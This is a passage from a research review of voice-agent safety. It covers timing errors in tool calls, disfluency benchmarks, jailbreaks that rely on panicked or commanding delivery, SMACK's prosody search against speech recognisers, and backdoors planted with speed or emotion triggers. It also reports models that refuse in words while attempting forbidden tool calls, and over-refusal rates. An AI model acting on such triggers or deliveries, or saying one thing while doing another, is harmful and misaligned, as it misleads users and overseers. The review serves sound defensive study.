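Suppose a customer tells a banking assistant "Transfer 50 euros to Robert", pauses, and adds "No, 40". The customer's words come from *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025), but the times below are invented to show what a 500-millisecond timer would do.

| Time (s) | Sound | What the agent does |
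|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.8 | "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" | Collects the speech |
| 1.8–2.3 | Silence | Runs the timer |
| 2.3 | Silence | Ends the turn and passes the sentence to the language model |
| 2.6 | Silence | Calls the transfer tool with the amount 50 and the name Robert |
| 2.7–3.3 | "No, 40" | Starts a new turn |
| 3.8 | Silence | Passes "No, 40" to the language model |

The outcome depends on what the transfer tool has done by 3.8 seconds. If the payment is still waiting on a screen, the agent can change the amount to 40. If the bank has already sent it, the agent has to get the money back, and if it mistakes "No, 40" for a new order, it may send another 40. *RASSG* (2026) uses the term "stale execution" for an action that is based on an outdated detail and that the agent can no longer cancel. It counts as an error even if the agent makes the correct call afterwards.

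A one-second timer would have kept the two sentences together, but it would have added half a second's wait after everything the customer says. Checking whether the words formed a complete sentence would not have helped, because "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" is complete. This makes it more dangerous than a fragment. If the customer had paused after "Transfer 50 euros to", the tool would have lacked a name and the agent would probably have asked for one. The same danger arises when a condition comes last, as when a customer says "cancel my subscription", pauses, and then adds "if the price goes up".

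### Six voice agents and 100 recordings

In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make the right tool calls when people speak disfluently. Twelve speakers, including some non-native English speakers, recorded 100 requests about travel, finance, housing and online shopping, mostly on the built-in microphones of everyday devices. The agents could search for flights, change the account that pays a bill or cancel an order, but all the tools were simulated and returned fixed answers.

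The recordings contain five kinds of disfluency: fillers, silent pauses, hesitations (fillers combined with repetition), false starts (dropping one request for another) and self-corrections (changing a detail). Five of the six systems take in speech directly. The sixth is a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the speech and GPT-4o reads the transcript. A system passed only if it called exactly the expected tools with all the right details.

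| System | Filler | Pause | Hesitation | False start | Self-correction | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 62% | 56% | 70% | 67% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 62% | 44% | 60% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 59% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% | 54% |
| Grok | 48% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 29% | 43% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Transcript pipeline | 45% | 44% | 60% | 50% | 18% | 45% |
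| Average | 53% | 44% | 58% | 50% | 37% | 49% |

Self-correction is the hardest category on average and the worst for three of the six systems. Lin and colleagues describe pauses as the weakest category for most systems, but in their own figures this is true only of GPT-Realtime.

The groups are small, though. The percentages are consistent with 29 recordings with fillers, 18 with pauses, 10 with hesitations, 12 with false starts and 17 with self-corrections. If so, GPT-Realtime's 59% on self-corrections is 10 successes out of 17, and its true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 78%.

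The benchmark also lacks a fluent version of each request, so there is no way to tell from it how many failures the disfluency caused. Fourteen recordings fall outside the groups above, and at least one of them is fluent. The systems passed about 52% of these 14 and 48% of the rest. If most of the 14 are fluent, disfluency in general had little effect, and self-correction is the exception. The type of task mattered much more. For example, GPT-Realtime passed 96% of the finance requests and 31% of the housing ones.

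A system fails if it calls the wrong tools, so an unnecessary but harmless flight search counts as a failure just as a wrong booking does. But GPT-4o, which judged the details, was told to accept numbers within 5%, so a system could pass with $1,040 instead of $1,000. The results therefore don't directly measure how often systems take harmful actions.

### Calls that start before the sentence ends

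A correction can come too late if the agent acts before the speaker has finished. Lin and colleagues recorded when each tool call began. Grok made its first call before the speaker had finished in 41.6% of cases, Ultravox in 23.2%, Gemini Live 2.5 in 17.9%, Gemini Live 3.1 in 16.9% and GPT-Realtime in 10.8%. Of these five systems, Grok scored lowest on self-corrections and GPT-Realtime highest, as would be expected if early calls use details that the speaker then corrects. With only five systems, this could be a coincidence.

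Users who hear an agent interrupt them know that something has gone wrong, but they get no warning when it silently calls a tool too early. Ultravox spoke over the user in 47.9% of its turns, mostly with phrases such as "Let me check on that", and Grok did so in 25.5%. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, but it still called a tool in 86% of those cases.

In one of the hard requests, a traveller changes the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search with Rome as the destination 2.27 seconds before the traveller finished speaking. Its spoken reply came 2.56 seconds after the traveller finished, and it did not correct the search in the almost five seconds between the call and the reply.

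The transcript pipeline also searched for Rome, although it made its call 1.79 seconds after the traveller had stopped speaking. Lin and colleagues explain that Whisper had finalised the first part of the sentence before the correction came, and GPT-4o never received the rest. Waiting longer would not have helped, because the error was already in the transcript. GPT-Realtime made its call 2.55 seconds after the traveller stopped and got everything right. Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox also sent the correct details, but their spoken replies were wrong. Ultravox interrupted the traveller to say that it would update a passport number.

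These six systems date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer versions of GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live have come out, so the results are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often current products make them.

### Corrections are easier when the whole sentence arrives first

In *VocalBench-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) removed the problem of timing by giving models complete recorded questions. They turned 2,300 general-knowledge questions into synthetic speech and disturbed them in nine ways, including background music and overlapping voices. They scored each of 22 models by dividing its accuracy on the disturbed questions by its accuracy on the fluent versions, so a model with a score of 90% kept nine tenths of its original accuracy.

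On average, the models kept 90% of their accuracy with pauses, 89% with fillers, 76% with repetitions and 74% with corrections, as when a speaker asks for the capital of Italy and then switches to France. They kept the least, 48%, on recordings that begin with irrelevant talk before the speaker says something like "Let's start over" and asks the question. On these recordings, each model kept either around 90% of its accuracy or only about a quarter.

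The researchers also varied the severity. The longest pause rose from 0.5 seconds at the mild level to 0.7 and then 0.9, and pauses became more frequent. Mild recordings had one or two fillers and severe ones had three to five. For corrections, the speaker asked one, two or three wrong questions before the right one. The table gives the averages for the 18 open models with results at every level.

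| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| Fillers | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Corrections | 73% | 70% | 70% |

Pauses and fillers do more harm as they accumulate, but one self-correction does nearly as much harm as three. These are averages, and individual models again differ widely. With one correction, the small model Mini-Omni kept 28% of its accuracy, while Kimi-Audio kept all of it.

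The models kept 95% of their accuracy when the speaker repeated whole words, but 65% when the speaker repeated sounds anywhere in a word, as in "mount-ountain". People who stammer would therefore face more errors than people who are just searching for words. The speech was synthetic, so the gap may differ for real speakers.

VocalBench-DF also tested a pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o, which kept 99% of its accuracy when speakers corrected themselves. A pipeline built from the same two components passed only 18% of the self-corrections in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, compared with 45% of all requests there. VocalBench-DF's task is easier, because it involves answering a question rather than filling in several tool calls. But the most likely reason for much of the gap is that in VocalBench-DF the correction was already in the transcript when GPT-4o began, and the model handles corrections well enough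 when it receives them in time.

### How much goes wrong with fluent speech

Tool calls often fail even when the speech is fluent. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages, with no deliberate disfluencies or background noise. On the English requests, the best system filled in the details of its tool calls correctly 60.6% of the time, averaged over five types of task. Scores reached 76% when the system had a single tool to use. No system exceeded 15% when one call depended on the result of another, such as finding a user's location before booking a cab.

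This shows why a failed call after an "um" is weak evidence that the "um" caused the failure. It is not a fluent-speech baseline for Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, because the models, tools and scoring are different.

The same benchmark measured how often the systems refused harmful requests, such as help with fraud. The best system refused 59.6% of those in English and the worst refused 7.5%, although they had instructions to refuse. When Jain and colleagues removed that instruction, the refusal rates of two of the systems fell to about a quarter. An attacker may therefore not need a vocal trick to make one of these systems misuse a tool. A test of such a trick has to count only the requests that the system refuses when they are made without it.

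### What would turn these tests into attacks

All three benchmarks measure accidental errors. The speakers in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 wanted the agent to succeed, and any wrong tool call counted as a failure, whether or not anyone could have gained from it. A test of deliberate attacks would need a target action chosen in advance, such as transferring 50 euros when the customer wants 40, and someone who places a pause or correction to cause that action.

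The natural matched-text test compares three versions of the same recording: one with no added pause, one with a pause just before the correction, and one with an equally long pause somewhere harmless. If the agent sends 50 euros in 60% of runs with the timed pause and in 10% with the harmless one, the timing accounts for 50 percentage points. Without the harmless pause, experimenters couldn't tell a successful attack from general confusion. They would also have to check the account afterwards, since an agent may cancel a tool call or report it wrongly. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations of voice agents checked the outside result or a record of the executed actions. Of the benchmarks that test actions with real human speech, only Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 executes the tool calls.

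No study published up to December 2026 appears to have run this kind of test with pauses, fillers or self-corrections. The closest work on timing is *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026), which found that the timing of a spoken interruption can change how often some full-duplex models comply with harmful requests. It did not involve tools or disfluent speech.

The published mechanisms suggest that an attacker who can edit or relay a recording could lengthen the silence before "no, 40" past the agent's limit. This would take no skill against a fixed timer, and even LiveKit's detector, on its default settings, would end the turn after 2.5 seconds of silence whatever came before. The attacker would gain little unless the first version of the order was already useful to them, because a pause can only cut an instruction short.

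The speaker could also be the attacker. A caller to a shop's refund line might ask for 500 euros, pause, and say "sorry, 50". If the agent has already paid out 500, the recording would support the caller's claim that they corrected themselves straight away and the agent was at fault. This would work only if the agent can pay without checking the amount against the order or asking the caller to confirm it. Even then it could fail, because Grok, the quickest of the tested systems to act, still waited for the speaker to finish more than half the time.

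## Can delivery alone make a model comply with a request it should refuse?

Delivery alone has made some older audio language models comply with requests they should refuse, but studies disagree widely about how often this works. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks change the words of the request, for example by putting it in a story. If delivery alone is enough, the transcript will not show why the model complied.

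### Ninety-five requests in six deliveries

The most detailed matched-text test is in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, by Jiachen Qian and Junyu Li. They took 100 harmful requests from public collections, on subjects such as violence, self-harm and privacy, and used a speech synthesiser to speak each one in six ways. They dropped three requests because the speech didn't match the text closely enough, one because of poor sound and one because it was a duplicate, then tested Qwen2-Audio on the other 95.

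Two language models and a keyword filter judged the answers. An attack counted as successful if at least two of the three labeled the answer harmful and the answer contained substantial harmful content, so evasive or empty replies counted as failures. Three people also judged 200 of the answers, and the automatic verdicts matched the human majority verdict about as well as the people agreed with each other.

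| Delivery | Successes out of 95 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding (a different speaker) | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

In the first six rows, each request was tried once. Typed requests succeeded four times, the same as requests spoken in a neutral voice. The other five deliveries succeeded seven to ten times as often, a gap far too large to be chance.

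The last row describes an attacker who tries all six deliveries. Comparing its 44 successes with the 4 for neutral speech would exaggerate the effect of delivery, because the neutral voice had only one attempt. The extra attempts also gained little. Panic alone worked on 38 requests, so the other five deliveries together added only six. If each delivery had worked on its own random selection of requests, the chance that at least one would succeed on a given request would be:

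1 − (91/95 × 57/95 × 60/95 × 63/95 × 66/95 × 67/95) ≈ 0.88

That would be about 84 requests. Instead, the different deliveries mostly worked on the same requests, and 51 requests failed every time. The particular emotion may therefore matter less than the departure from ordinary speech. Panicked speech was faster and higher-pitched than neutral speech, and commanding speech was slower and lower-pitched, but both often worked.

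GPT-4o complied with 15 of the 95 requests when the attack had six attempts at each. With one attempt, typed requests succeeded 1.5% of the time and neutral speech 2.1%. Qian and Li don't give the counts behind these percentages, and no whole number out of 95 is 1.5%, so the comparison may involve a different number of trials. They report less detailed results for two other models. With six attempts, the attack succeeded 21.2% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8% on SALMONN, an open model, compared with 2% to 7% for the single-attempt controls.

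### Emotional words and an emotional voice

A frightened person usually chooses different words as well as sounding different. To separate the effects of wording and voice, Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases around the requests, then combined the text with and without these phrases with both kinds of voice.

| Wording | Flat voice | Emotional voice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 of 95 | 44 of 95 |
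| Emotional | 11 of 95 | 48 of 95 |

The researchers conclude that the voice matters much more than the wording. Adding emotional words to an emotional voice led to compliance with only four more requests, a difference that was not statistically significant in their own test.

The comparison between 11 and 44 may be unfair, though, because 44 is the result for all six attempts together, and Qian and Li do not state how many attempts the emotional wording had. If it had only one, it would be fairer to compare 11 with the 28 to 38 successes that each delivery had on its own. The voice would still have the larger effect, but by a factor of about three rather than four.

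### What the controls leave open

Qian and Li used the same speech software for all the recordings and set them to the same loudness. Five of the deliveries also used the same synthetic woman's voice. That voice could not go low enough for the commanding delivery, so they used a man's voice instead. The commanding delivery's 29 successes could therefore come partly from the change of speaker. Without this delivery, the combined result falls only from 44 to 40, so the change of speaker can't explain the main finding.

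The controls don't show which feature of the voice weakened the refusals. The panicked version was faster than neutral speech, and its pitch was higher and varied more. The fast version comes closest to changing one feature, but its pitch also varied slightly more than in neutral speech. The six deliveries weren't designed to separate pitch from pace, which would take four versions of each request: neither changed, only pitch changed, only pace changed, and both changed.

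The model may also have misheard some words, even after the researchers removed the worst recordings. Mishearing would usually make the attack less successful, because an answer counts as a success only if it contains harmful content. But if the model missed a single alarming word and understood the rest, it might answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

In a small test with human speech, three people each recorded 20 requests. Coached panic worked in 25 of 60 recordings (41.7%) and a commanding voice in 19 of 60 (31.7%), close to the synthetic results of 40.0% and 30.5%. However, Qian and Li give no result for the same people speaking neutrally, so the test doesn't show how much their delivery contributed. The 60 recordings also share speakers and requests, which makes them weaker evidence than 60 separate cases.

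The subject of the request also seemed to matter, though the groups were small. With six attempts, the attack worked on 10 of 15 requests about self-harm and 10 of 17 about illegal activities, but only 4 of 14 involving hate speech. Qian and Li suggest that the model may treat a distressed voice as a sign of a crisis and try to help at once. That would fit the self-harm results, but it wouldn't explain why fast or whispered speech works.

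### A weaker refusal signal inside the model

Researchers can look for signs of refusal in the numbers a model calculates while it processes a request. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, describe one way to do this in text models. They average these numbers over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and use the difference as a "refusal direction":

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

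μ is the average list of numbers at one layer of the model, and dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1. If h is the list for a new request, the refusal signal is h · r, which multiplies the matching entries of h and r and adds the results. A high value means the model is processing the request much as it processes harmful ones.

Qian and Li used a similar direction in Qwen2-Audio. The signal averaged +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech, −0.24 for commanding speech and −0.31 for panic. When they replaced the numbers in one component of the model with those from harmless inputs, the model gave fewer harmful answers. Random replacements had little effect. They treat this work as exploratory and give no success rates for the replacement test.

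The refusal signal matches the model's behaviour only loosely. Commanding speech weakened it more than fast speech did, but got the model to comply less often. An unusual voice could also shift many of the model's internal numbers at once, so the change in this signal may accompany the failed refusals without causing them. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction does not always reduce refusals. Across five text models, refusals fell in three and rose in two, going from 78% to 94% in Qwen3-14B.

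### Other studies find smaller effects

Three other studies tested how delivery affects refusals. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the words and the speaker fixed. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) kept the words fixed when comparing deliveries, but in most tests the words were a story containing the harmful request. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the words fixed in some tests but rewrote them in its full attack.

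| Test | Same words? | Model | Neutral or original voice | Changed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Li, one attempt | Yes | Qwen2-Audio | 4.2% | 29.5% to 40.0% |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% to 2.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, plain requests | Yes | GPT-4o Realtime | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, requests in a story | Yes | GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 53.6% to 56.7% |
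| *StyleBreak*, full attack | No | Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 30.5% |

Feng and colleagues had a synthesiser speak 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three intensities. They kept an emotional recording only if at least three people agreed on its emotion and intensity. Qwen2-Audio, one of the ten models they tested, gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the fearful recordings, the same rate as for neutral ones. Qian and Li found a rate of 40% for panic in the same model. The two studies' neutral rates are much closer (4.2% in Qian and Li's, 1.5% in Feng and colleagues'), so differences in the requests or the judges probably don't explain most of the gap between the panic and fear results.

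The recordings are a more likely cause, since the two teams used different speech software and voices. Feng and colleagues also gave the models a short written instruction to respond to the speech, which may have affected the refusals. They published their recordings, but Qian and Li withheld theirs to limit misuse, so other researchers can't easily test models on both sets.

The speaker's emotion affected some of the other models, but it did not always help the attacker. An angry voice raised the share of harmful answers from 3.3% to 8.0% in MiniCPM-o 2.6. In SALMONN 7B, the neutral voice produced the highest share, 34.2%, and anger lowered it to 22.3%.

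Feng and colleagues report that medium emotional intensity was often the most dangerous. For each model, they took the emotion that had produced the most harmful answers and compared its three intensities. Medium intensity produced the most harmful answers in five of the ten models, low in two and high in two, with one tie. If intensity made no difference, medium would still come first in at least five of the nine untied models about 14% of the time. Most of its leads were also small. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, medium intensity produced about six more harmful answers out of 520 than high intensity. The clearest jump was at high intensity, where MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 16.9% of very angry requests, compared with 3.7% of moderately angry ones. A test that used only extreme emotions could miss some failures, but these results don't establish that medium intensity is generally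 the most dangerous.

### Delivery combined with a story or new wording

Yu and colleagues designed five speaking styles, ranging from authoritative to warm, based partly on the persuasion research by Guyer and colleagues. Delivery made little difference to plain requests. An urgent voice raised their success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime (about two more requests out of 300) and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash (about four more).

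Delivery had a larger effect when a story had already weakened the refusals. Averaged over three collections of requests, the five styles raised the success rate by 5 to 9 percentage points on GPT-4o Realtime and 13 to 15 on Qwen2.5-Omni. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the change ranged from a 3-point drop to a 2-point rise. Yu and colleagues' figures for the three models together give an average gain of 6 to 8 points, although their paper describes it as 10 to 20.

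Even the gain on Qwen2.5-Omni is uncertain. The neutral voice's reported success rate on the same collection of requests is 56.2% in one comparison and 80.3% in another. The best style reached 84.6%, so the gain could be 28 points or only 4. Also, 87% of the failed attacks on this model ended in broken-off or repetitive text, not in a refusal. A style could therefore raise the success rate by helping the model finish its answer, without making it any less likely to refuse.

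Their highest success rate, 98.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from an attack that also rewrites the words over many rounds. The same attack reached 89.6% with an ordinary voice. In a small check with human speech, an authoritative delivery raised the number of successful attacks out of 20 from 9 to 11 on GPT-4o and from 12 to 14 on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*StyleBreak* tests words and voice separately before combining them. With the original words, emotional voices raised the attack success rate by an average of 9.1 points across four open models. Rewriting the words in an emotional style was generally more effective than changing the voice, the opposite of what Qian and Li found. However, *StyleBreak* used GPT-4 to rewrite each whole request, which also tended to disguise its purpose, while Qian and Li added phrases around the request.

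In the full attack, software chooses an emotion, age and gender for the voice of each request. On Qwen2-Audio, with three attempts per request, rewriting the requests raised the success rate from 10.0% to 15.3%. Adding randomly chosen voices raised it to 17.2%, and letting the software choose the voices instead raised it to 30.5%. Random voices therefore added only about 2 points on this model, though they added 15 on another.

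The speaker's apparent age and gender also affected how often requests succeeded when the words stayed the same. Requests in men's voices succeeded more often than those in women's voices, by an average of 8.3 points, and requests in elderly voices succeeded more often than those in children's voices, by 13.3 points. This supports the concern about the male voice in Qian and Li's commanding condition, although age and gender affected Qwen2-Audio the least of the four models.

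Delivery also affects how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests harmless requests that seem harmful. With the same wording, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a neutral voice and 45.5% in a fearful one, while Gemini 2.5's refusals rose from 65.8% to 67.3%. If a voice makes a model refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests alike, it may be making the model less cautious in general rather than making harmful requests seem acceptable. An attack test needs to include matching harmless requests to tell which is happening.

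Many safety tests can't detect any of these effects. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) uses a single neutral speaker so that tone can't affect its comparison between typed and spoken requests. This control is sensible for that comparison, but a model could pass the test and still comply with a request it should refuse when the speaker sounds panicked.

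The matched-text results support the idea that delivery can weaken refusals, but they don't establish a typical size for the effect. The figures from Qian and Li look like the high end. All four studies of harmful requests used models that companies have since replaced, and none covers the leading voice systems of late 2026.

### A failed refusal is not yet a wrong action

In these tests, a model that complies produces harmful text. An agent can also make tool calls, which may not match what it says. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six text models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools for work in areas such as finance and medicine. In one case, a model told the user it had to follow data protection rules while it requested forbidden clinical data.

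Even when the instructions stressed safety, the models refused in words but attempted a forbidden action in 219 runs, about 5% of those with harmful requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden action in 211 of them, all of which would have been counted as safe in a test based only on its replies.

Gupta and colleagues gave five models matching versions of the same harmful request, with and without tools, and calculated how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over:

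Share of refusals lost = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests refused in chat)

Of the harmful requests refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call when tools were available ranged from 10% to 52%. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call for 52% of those it had refused. The requests in the tool versions also named the tools, so this difference in wording may explain part of the drop in refusals.

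The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, much as it was with panicked speech in Qwen2-Audio. Panic and tools together might be worse than either alone, but panic could also make less difference when the model has tools. Suppose a model without tools gives harmful answers to 4 of 100 requests in a neutral voice and 40 in a panicked one. With tools, it might take the unsafe action for 50 requests in the neutral voice and 60 in the panicked one. Panic would then add 10 failures with tools, compared with 36 without, even though the model would be more dangerous with tools in both voices.

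A model that agrees to a harmful request may fail to carry it out. Xu and colleagues point out that current tests of spoken tool use measure whether a model can form a command, but not whether anyone authorised the command or whether it worked. They cite a customer-service benchmark in which systems that take in sound directly completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. These tasks were legitimate, but an agent that struggles to change a booking would probably also struggle with a harmful task with several steps.

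### Harmful spoken requests to models with tools

VoiceAgentBench comes closest to combining the two kinds of test. Jain and colleagues adapted its harmful requests from AgentHarm, a set written to test agents. In English, the three models that take audio input refused at most 52% of these requests, while the three transcript-based systems refused 39% to 60%. Removing tone therefore does not by itself make an agent refuse reliably.

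This benchmark includes a range of speakers and accents, but Jain and colleagues did not compare different deliveries of the same request. They did find that Kimi-Audio refused 52% of harmful requests in English and less than 3% in six Indian languages. The English and Indian-language requests were not identical, but an attacker might gain more from changing the language than from sounding frightened.

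*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents that take in sound, finds that tests of vocal manipulation mostly score the model's immediate reply and rarely track how the manipulation affects the agent's later actions. No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have kept the wording of a harmful request fixed, varied its delivery and checked which tool calls followed.

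The chat results don't show whether a frightened voice would make an agent more or less likely to comply. In the bank test by Bartelds and colleagues, when fear had a clear effect, it made the agents more careful, and they passed the transfer to staff. A panicked voice made Qwen2-Audio more likely to give harmful answers. The two tests used different kinds of request, and an agent that handles money will receive both. The bank's customer made a permitted request that fear gave a reason to question, while the requests to Qwen2-Audio were harmful in any voice.

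## Can an attacker search for a harmful prosody or plant one as a hidden trigger?

Researchers have done both. They have varied the prosody of a sentence until a speech recogniser transcribed it incorrectly, and they have altered training data so that a model answers harmful requests whenever the speech has a certain speed or emotion. Both methods are harder than putting on a panicked voice, because a search can take hundreds of attempts with feedback after each one, and a hidden trigger requires access to a model's training.

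### Searching for a sentence that software mishears

At USENIX Security 2023, Yu, Chang and colleagues presented *SMACK*, an attack that changes the prosody of a recording so that people still hear the original sentence but a speech recogniser transcribes a different one, such as "open the door". The new prosody only has to confuse the recogniser, whether or not it sounds sure or unsure, so even an agent that receives only the transcript could get the wrong instruction.

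Earlier attacks usually added faint noise without changing the delivery. They adjusted the sound point by point until the software made the mistake the attacker wanted. Researchers still use this approach against audio language models. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) uses noise to degrade Qwen2-Audio's speech recognition, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) looks for a single disturbance that steers any recording towards a chosen command.

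SMACK uses a speech generator that takes the text, the original recording and a list of numbers that controls the prosody from moment to moment. The attacker changes only the list. The search starts with a group of candidate lists, generates speech from each, and scores the speech on how closely its transcript matches the target phrase and how natural it is, as rated by software. It keeps the best candidates, mixes and alters them, and repeats. Once a candidate comes close, the search tries small random changes around it and moves in the direction that improves the score.

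The score compares the sounds of words as well as their letters, because spelling alone is a poor measure of how close two words are. Changing "book" to "back" takes two letter edits, as does changing it to "ok", but "back" sounds much more like "book" and is easier to mistake for it.

The attacker only needs to be able to submit recordings and read the transcripts, and does not need to know how the recogniser works. A successful attack took 1,157 submissions on average. Yu and colleagues tested five recognisers: DeepSpeech 2, CMU Sphinx, and commercial services from Google, Microsoft and iFlytek. The success rate averaged 84.9%, ranging from 79.7% for Sphinx to 90.6% for iFlytek.

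The other two systems, GMM-UBM and ivector-PLDA, identify speakers. To fool them, the attacker also needs the confidence score that the system gives with each decision, but doesn't need a recording of the person being impersonated. SMACK made the systems misidentify the speaker as the chosen person in 99.2% of attempts, though each system was set up to recognize only five people.

Success depended on the target phrase. "Open the door" always worked, while "transfer evil a thousand dollars" worked 73.3% of the time. Phrases that share sounds with the original sentence were generally easier, which helps an attacker who can choose the original. Playing the recordings through a loudspeaker was much less reliable than sending the file directly, and worked 56.8% of the time at half a metre and 30.4% at two metres.

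In the listener study, 168 people heard recordings without being told what the study was about. They transcribed 4.7% of the words in the SMACK recordings incorrectly, compared with 2.2% in the originals and 18.8% in recordings from an older attack that adds noise. On a five-point scale, they rated the quality of the SMACK recordings 3.58, the originals 3.77 and the older attack's recordings 1.89. Most people therefore heard the original words in a fairly natural voice. But the transcription test had only four recordings of each type, and listeners who suspected tampering might have been more critical.

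Yu and colleagues measured wrong transcripts and misidentified speakers, but not whether a system acted on the audio. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) came closer to measuring this by trying SMACK recordings made for Google's recogniser on other commercial systems. Some temporarily fooled Samsung's assistant, Bixby. The survey counted attacks played aloud only if they triggered the malicious command.

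The systems SMACK attacked are older than today's voice agents, and detection has since improved. When *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) repeated the attack on DeepSpeech 2, the attack worked 87.6% of the time, but a new detector caught about 96% of the successful recordings.

### Searches on audio language models

Later searches have mostly tried to get a harmful answer from an audio language model, and they change more than the prosody. The nearest successor to SMACK is the *StyleBreak* attack from the last section, which chooses among 70 combinations of emotion, age and gender. Li and colleagues found that the most effective voice varied by request, so they trained a small network to choose one for each request. The network learned its choices on Qwen2-Audio, but they also raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o by 2 to 10 points without further training. Those gains include the effect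 of rewriting the requests in emotional language.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tried many versions of each request on ten open models and counted a success if any version worked.

| Form of the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% |
| Many versions with different tempo, pitch, noise, echo or added silence | 22.3% |
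| Request inside a story | 37.6% |
| Many versions with different language, accent, emotion, age, gender or pace | 45.8% |

The last row is weaker evidence for the effect of delivery than it looks, because some versions were in another language, so the words changed too. Making more attempts also raises the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance, at least one of eight or nine attempts would succeed about 46% of the time even if delivery made no difference. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of repetition. A fair test would repeat the plain request as often as the search tries new voices.

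*ARENA* (2026) shows how much a search can gain from feedback. After each failure, it revises the speech, the background sound or the wording. Without revisions, it succeeded 23% to 30% of the time on three models. With up to 30 rounds, it reached 88% on Audio Flamingo 3, 74% on Qwen2-Audio and 68% on MiMo-Audio. *ERIS* (2025) uses an evolutionary search much like SMACK's, but it varies the background sounds mixed with a harmful request and does not change the speaker's prosody.

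Nobody appears to have kept the words and speaker fixed and searched through prosody alone until an agent made the wrong tool call. In Qian and Li's tests, panic worked on 40% of requests, but they tried only a few ready-made deliveries, so an unrestricted search might find something more effective. Such a search would be harder to run against a working agent, because a bank, for example, might notice a thousand failed attempts to move money. An attacker could instead search in private on a similar model and hope that the result carried over, as some of the recordings made for Google did.

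### Pitch and rhythm as triggers

An attacker plants a backdoor during training by adding examples that pair a trigger with the response they want. The model learns this pairing along with its normal task.

Vocal triggers first worked on small models that only sort recordings into categories. In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Yao, Yang and colleagues stretched or squeezed the syllables in some training recordings and gave those recordings the wrong label. They attacked models that recognise single words, such as "left", "right" and "stop", and models that recognise emotions. On one collection of spoken words, altering 150 to 200 recordings, less than 1% of the training data, made the trigger work more than 99.9% of the time.

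In the same comparison, an earlier pitch trigger worked almost as often but needed 300 to 400 altered recordings. It also added a short masking sound, so it was not purely a change of pitch. The rhythm changes were large too, with the main results coming from speech stretched to twice its length or squeezed to half. Yao and colleagues call the rhythm trigger imperceptible based on software checks of sound quality, words and speaker identity, but a person might well notice a word that lasts twice as long as usual.

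The attacker needs to change the training recordings and their labels but has no control over the training. The attack makes the model mislabel a recording. A robot that obeys one-word commands could mistake a drawn-out "stop" for "go", but these experiments didn't connect the models to a robot.

### Which cues work as triggers in audio language models

*Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) planted triggers in three audio language models. The models learned to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the recording had a particular speed, emotion, background noise, accent or volume. The researchers put the trigger in 5% of the training examples from their collection of 2,000 harmful requests, and mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to keep the models useful. The table shows how often each trigger produced a harmful answer.

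| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
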